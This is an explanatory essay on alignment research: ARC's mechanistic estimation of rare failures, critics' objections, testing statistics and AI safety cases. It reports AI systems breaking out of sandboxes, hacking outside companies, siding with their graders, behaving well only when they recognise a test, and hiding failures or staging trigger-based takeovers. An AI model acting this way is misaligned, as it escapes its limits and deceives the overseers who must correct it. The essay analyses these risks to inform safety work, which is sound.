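Estimating the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples, a million for each, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18. This is an example of low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model fails when failures are too rare to appear in samples.

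The algorithm needs fewer samples only because the conditions are known to be independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The algorithm has to derive independence from the structure of the network, because 3 million samples would be far too few to check it at this level of precision.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is a deduction of this sort. The term has no exact definition, but the working rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. If 100 inputs are then run and the output is 1 every time, a sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest,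 giving an average of about 0.0001. It could give 1 only on the basis of an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people try, though it seems excessive for an ordinary program.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle: with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ. It takes a context c and an input x, and returns a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. For each network design there should be an estimator, Est, and for all weights θ there should be an explanation h whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. For every tolerance ε, Est must run in time at most a constant times

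(1/ε²) × Time(M_θ),

and its error must satisfy

Avg_c[(Est(θ, h, c, ε) − Avg_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × Avg_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Avg is an average and Var is the variance. The limits on Est's time and expected squared error are those of averaging 1/ε² runs on random inputs. With ε = 0.01, for example, Est gets as much time as 10,000 runs would take and must be at least as accurate. The context c is there to prevent cheating, because if Est had only one question to answer, the explanation could contain the answer.

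An estimator that only matches the accuracy of sampling is too weak for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so an estimator that always answered zero would meet the error bound whenever p was below about ε². With time for 10,000 runs, it would meet the bound for any catastrophe rarer than about 1 in 10,000. ARC therefore needs to beat sampling by a wide margin, and expects to do so on trained networks because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

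The goal is only to match sampling in general, because some facts have no explanation. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but uses only ten of them, and outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. An explanation can show that only ten bits matter, but the 49% is an accident, so the estimator has to run the cases to find it. If it has time for only 512, it can run those and assume that half of the rest output 1, which is only slightly better than sampling.

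The principle as stated has to hold for the worst possible weights. It promises that a good explanation exists, but gives no way to find one. ARC's "train and explain" version addresses this. For every training procedure T, which turns a seed s into weights T(s), there should be an explaining procedure H that takes at most a constant times as long and produces the explanation H(s). The error bound then becomes an average over seeds as well as contexts:

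Avg_{c,s}[(Est(T(s), H(s), c, ε) − Avg_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × Avg_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the whole process takes twice as long, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the estimator only has to be accurate on average over seeds, so it could be almost exact for 999,999 seeds in a million and badly wrong for the other one. This version therefore applies to a training recipe as a whole, and doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network the recipe might produce.

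### Why ARC wants to watch training

The explaining procedure runs alongside training because the finished weights may not be enough to explain the network. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does with its inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting them would be no more useful than running the network. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it.

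Watching training also helps detect a simpler kind of problem. A training procedure might try many random sets of weights and keep the set that, by chance, fails most often. Nothing about the chosen weights would explain their high failure rate, but anyone who saw how they were selected would expect it.

ARC doesn't yet know how to write down the structure it finds. Its best guess is that an explanation should resemble a compressed description of the weights, such as a short program that could have produced them. The ARC researcher who describes this plan says that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure on simple ones would be "a huge red flag".

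### What the methods can do so far

In an early test on small language models, ARC's method for estimating the probability of rare outputs did worse than importance sampling. This standard technique draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling. For instance, if a certain kind of input appears 1,000 times more often than normal, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one. Importance sampling still depends on finding inputs that trigger the output, so it offers little help against a trigger that nobody can produce.

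ARC did much better in 2026 on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. To reach an error of about ε on a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling, although it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code.

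The results for rare events are more relevant to catastrophe. The method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than 1 in N, using about as much computation as N samples require. If N is a million, such an event has a probability of about 1 in 100 million.

But random networks have not learned anything, so they contain no hidden plans. The method leaves out complicated correlations that training can make important, and ARC expects to need an explanation that identifies them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would extend the result through training, is still missing, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

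ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard trained networks can be to understand even when they are tiny. It contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-weight model that handles lists of two numbers, the researchers worked out from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a 32-weight model that handles lists of three, and their estimate of its accuracy is roughly as efficient as sampling.

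Researchers have not yet been able to fully explain a 432-weight model that handles lists of ten. The model is right 95.3% of the time, and they know what some of its 16 hidden neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number seen up to the previous step, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have dense connections that they have not worked out, and small errors in their explanation add up. They cannot use what they know to estimate the model's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough. This is direct evidence that researchers can understand individual neurons and still be unable to explain the behaviour of the whole network.

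### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC after about a year, sceptical of its plans. His *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) questions whether ARC's estimates could ever cover real use. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always appear together, it is 25 million times higher. The probability therefore depends on how people write prompts, which nobody can deduce from the network.

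ARC's response at the time was that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself knows. Matolcsi doubted that this would help with ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably does not know how often something will trigger it. He also found the phrase unclear. It might refer to probabilities that training has somehow built into the weights, but after a year at ARC he still could not explain what that meant. Or it might refer to a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal to attack is to appear. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but he saw this as the older problem of getting a model to reveal any belief it wants to hide. The relevant information is present when the model makes its plan, and it is not obvious that calculations about a whole distribution of inputs would capture it.

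Developers could instead ignore the real distribution, let an adversary invent distributions, and train the model to lower its estimated risk on all of them. Matolcsi considered this more promising, but the adversary would have to describe realistic situations in which the model might misbehave, without being able to point to a single example of misbehavior. The estimates would also have to be reliable enough that training lowers the actual risk and not just the estimated risk.

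He then recalls an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and then launches a coup. If nobody can factor the number during training, nobody can include the signal in a test. But if somebody factors it later, the model can recognise the factors by multiplying them together, and it will attack. If inputs were drawn from a distribution of guessed factors, the right ones would appear with a probability below 1 in 10^300, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to influence training. Matolcsi says that ARC recognised the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated method, but had not proposed one.

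His greatest worry was that estimating such low probabilities might be impossible. As an example, he asked how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random dictionary words, to write at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. A story could lead to that threat in countless unlikely ways. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* raises a related doubt about ARC's plan to flag outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. A scheming model might cooperate in training and later attack for the same reason, which is to gain power. A detector strict enough to flag the attack might also raise false alarms whenever a well-behaved model dealt with something new.

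ARC's 2026 work addresses some of this. Matolcsi was especially worried about facts that a model picks up from the world, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which no analysis of the network can explain. If ARC accepted too many such facts without explanation, it might accept "the model tells the truth" as one of them. Christiano replied that ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they come from outside data. For example, a chess model's chance of winning after losing its queen would need an explanation when the opponent is a known program.

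ARC now accepts ordinary sampling for the outside data. Gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data this way. Developers could measure how often people ask for homework help, then calculate mechanistically how the model would respond. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that sampling and mechanistic analysis cannot be combined, but it requires assumptions about the real distribution, and ARC has done little concrete work on it. Rare correlations between properties of prompts, as in Matolcsi's example, would still be hard to measure.

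Christiano also gave a clearer account of "what the model knows" than Matolcsi had. ARC would learn whatever facts about the environment it needs to predict the model's training performance, and he expects those to include everything the model could have learned. This account remains untested. The results on random networks show that a mechanistic method can beat sampling in at least one setting, which partly answers the doubt about whether the approach works at all. ARC's 2026 overview still gives no solution for the RSA-2048 trigger.

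### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. He argues that when a computation does something surprising, people have in essentially every case eventually found an explanation that roughly predicts the result. Examples would be simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, or a search algorithm succeeding 99% of the time when it should succeed 1% of the time. Neural networks are the striking exception, since nobody can predict from a large model's weights how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem. Christiano thinks they differ from other computations only in being much more complex.

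Christiano's riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and he hopes that it could find their explanations too, if people knew how to set up the search. He gives this less than even odds. *AlgZoo* is some evidence against it, because training produced a 432-weight model that researchers have not fully explained despite years of progress in interpretability. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers analysed the model largely by hand and ARC is betting on an automated search.

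If both bets succeed, Christiano expects large benefits for safety. Someone who knew why a model was accurate in training could predict when it would stop being accurate, for instance because it gives true answers only when it classifies its input as training data. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

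## The objection that average-case safety and iteration are enough

If nobody can specify every catastrophe, search every input or explain a large network, a worst-case guarantee may be out of reach for years. Some critics think this matters little, because a model can be safe enough if it has roughly the right values, it behaves well in the situations it meets, and its developers fix what goes wrong.

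### Values that nobody attacks

Alex Turner, who denies that alignment needs a judge so hard to fool, traces the demand for robustness to a particular design. One part of the system proposes plans, another part called the grader scores them, and the system is built only to find plans with high scores. Such a system in effect searches for the grader's mistakes. Even when the task is as simple as planting flowers, it looks for any bizarre plan that would trick the grader into giving an enormous score. Turner thinks nobody will build a grader that survives this search, so any design that needs one will fail.

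The problem grows with the number of plans compared. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but gets a wildly inflated score. Someone who compares five plans will almost never see one. A system that compares a billion will find about a thousand, and it will choose one of them because their scores are the highest.

Turner illustrates his alternative with a story about a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard itself. Either way, he behaves well at first. But a boy who cares about her judgement will start to exploit its flaws as he gets cleverer. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so he spends more time near the gym teacher. Eventually he discovers a strange pattern of scribbles that would make her rate him a million times higher, and he draws that instead of studying. A boy who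 cares about working hard has no reason to look for such tricks, because they would not get any work done.

Values of this second kind can be imperfect without causing disaster. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well. Turner also imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. He would fail a test that covered every possible situation, but if he knows this about himself, his good values will lead him to stay away from the house.

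One critic replied that Turner had only hidden the conflict. If a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds and it learns a slightly different concept of a diamond, the AI may think it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds, while the programmer thinks it has exploited a loophole. Turner accepts that a superintelligent system with the wrong values could kill everyone. His argument shows that developers may not need a grader that scores every conceivable plan correctly. But they still need some reason to believe that training has produced an AI like the boy who cares about work, and the two boys behave alike as long as their mother is cleverer than they are.

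Turner's argument depends on training a model to care about the task itself, but some evidence suggests that training can make a model care more about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This was a single run of an older model, and safety training might have changed the result.

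### Behaving well on the inputs that arise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a model can be safe without having exactly the right values. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that produce good behaviour in training and catastrophic behaviour later. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, finds such drives plausible but thinks they imply only that a model will do something strange on some possible input. In his view, safety depends on how the model behaves on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power.

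He compares this with recognising cats. Deliberately altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool image classifiers, so their concept of a cat is somewhat alien, but they still recognise cats in new photographs reliably enough to be useful. Likewise, a model might learn "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The difference does no harm unless one of those cases comes up. Two honest people might disagree about what honesty requires in a far-fetched example, and that alone is no reason to expect either to lie.

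Carlsmith accepts that small errors are dangerous in a system that tries to shape the whole future around a goal, because strong optimisation will lead to outcomes where the goal differs from what people want. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and reject any action that involves going rogue. Rejecting such actions probably takes a less exact concept than optimising for a goal does, much as recognising a cat takes a less exact concept than drawing the most cat-like picture possible. But many useful models will also pursue long-term objectives, which give them a reason to look for ways around their restrictions, and a model that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying.

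Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because greater intelligence would give it more options. Natural selection gave people drives that led them to have children, but the invention of contraception showed that those drives were far from a desire for children. Carlsmith answers that developers could restrict increases in a model's intelligence to periods when it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it extensively before giving it more access. The step from testing to real use might then be fairly small. This is a reasonable plan, but at some point the model will have its first real opportunity to go rogue, and Carlsmith concedes that his argument gives no extra reason for comfort about scheming models or about getting that first critical try right.

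Some users also look for unusual inputs. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may try thousands of phrasings, so a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests could be common among theirs.

### What a clean test record can show

How much testing would it take to show that a model meets Carlsmith's standard? Suppose it passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean record is

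(1 − p)^10,000.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have revealed at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a model that fails 3 times in 10,000 would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

Relying on average-case safety and iteration may be acceptable when the stakes are low, but if a single failure could be fatal, 10,000 tests without a failure give almost no reassurance. To be 95% confident that a model fails at most once in N uses on average, developers need about 3N such tests, or three billion for a billion uses. Even then, the chance of at least one failure in those billion uses could be as high as 63%. To be equally confident that this chance is at most 1%, they would need about 300 billion tests.

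Precautions can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose they leave only one use in 100,000 that gives the model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. A billion uses would then include 10,000 dangerous ones, and developers could meet the 1% standard if the model passed about three million tests on dangerous inputs without a failure. Automated testing on that scale is feasible, but it is hard to make the test inputs realistic without creating real danger.

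These calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. A model that always recognised tests and caused harm only outside them would pass even 300 billion tests.

### Finding failures and fixing them

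Most engineering relies on finding faults and correcting them. Christiano's analysis of low-stakes settings supports doing the same with AI wherever a few failures cannot cause lasting harm.

Developers have had some success with this. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a model. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026).

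Failures outside tests have also led to changes. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

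In that case people noticed the failure and could recover from it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if people can see the problems and keep trying to fix them, they will probably survive. Most of the danger therefore comes from situations where they can't, for instance because the system hides the problem or the first failure is irreversible.

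Christiano explains in *Returning to ARC* how fixing failures could hide them. When developers penalise bad behaviour, a model may keep pursuing reward and get better at avoiding the penalty. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely. A powerful enough model might escape human control so that it can cheat without being penalised. Its developers would try to notice, regain control and retrain it, which gives the model a reason to stop them.

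Christiano would worry even more about a model with an ambitious long-term goal, though it might look better. If it wanted people to deploy it as widely as possible, it would do whatever made it seem aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reinforce the goal, and further training might only make the model smarter. Shlegeris's distinction implies that repeated testing helps much less against a hostile model than against a flawed training process.

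Anthropic made progress on the behaviour it measured, but Mythos 5.2 still went outside the sandbox in about one scenario in 32. We can't tell from that rate why the behaviour became rarer. The model may have become less willing to break the rules, or better at recognising when someone would catch it.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* was much more pessimistic about developers' record. They said recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, even though developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. They also complained that models had hacked several outside companies for weeks before anyone noticed. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is some evidence against the first complaint, since it shows that a developer can greatly reduce at least one kind of misbehaviour. It is not evidence against the complaint about slow detection, because developers cannot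 fix a failure until they find it.

### Safety cases instead of proofs

Without a proof, developers need another way to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Several have adopted the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. "Acceptably safe" is a weaker standard than a worst-case guarantee, and a safety case can combine many kinds of evidence.

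OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

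In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 describes how the process is meant to work. The safety case covers the model's training, its containment and the systems that monitor it. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

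OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, use by staff and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI says that during research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

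This part of the argument partly resembles a worst-case guarantee, since good containment should hold whatever the model tries to do. But staff use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and OpenAI's code. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI then depends more on alignment, which it checks largely by testing how the model behaves. The argument therefore relies more on average-case evidence just when the model has more opportunities to do harm.

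Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of safety cases for AI, which they say usually treat a model as safe to release because its developers could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the evidence. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism because they apply during training. But an aircraft engineer can usually explain why a part will hold, and nobody can give that kind of explanation for a large neural network.

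Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A dissenting report and several vetoes are sensible protections, but they work only if reviewers are willing to stop a valuable training run.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

In 2018 Christiano treated a worst-case guarantee as close to essential. He now thinks that methods without one will probably be good enough in principle, at least for a while. In *Returning to ARC* he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI.

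He worries that many methods could fail together. Researchers are trying to train models into better habits, but capable models may learn to game their training however it is set up. Monitoring may stop working when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if another AI points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem, but developers might have no good way to fix it.

The other 70–80% still carries risk, because Christiano sees a very good chance that existing methods could work but developers will not apply them well enough. His overall estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is also about 20–30%, which puzzled one commenter, since poor implementation should add to the risk. Christiano replied that if existing methods broke down, people could still avoid a takeover by finding new methods or agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI. For example, suppose there is a 25%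 chance that the methods break down, and that takeover follows in half of those cases and in one in six of the cases where the methods do not break down. The total risk is then 25%.

Another commenter asked how current methods could scale to superhuman AI when, by Christiano's account, they do not align even current models. Christiano answered that methods "break down," in his sense, when people can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He said that existing systems will not take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now.

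The commenter was not convinced that there was much to push. They thought that most alignment work consists of more reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that the case for this working on superintelligence is very weak. Christiano counts such work among existing methods and is more optimistic that it will help. His definition of when methods break down resolves the apparent contradiction, but it sets a low bar, because a model could lie, cheat and break into other companies' computers without the methods having broken down yet.

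Christiano acknowledges that one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that existing methods can still be improved. He sees ARC's technical programme as the most promising single backup plan if those methods fail. He gives it a roughly 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals and, taking that into account, expects the next few years of work to reduce takeover risk by only a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

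He wants to start now because a slowdown in AI development would probably add months or years, not decades, and people would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. He also doubts that watching current methods fail would show anyone how to replace them. A model that hacks Hugging Face to get reward and one that tries to take over the US government might differ only in capability.
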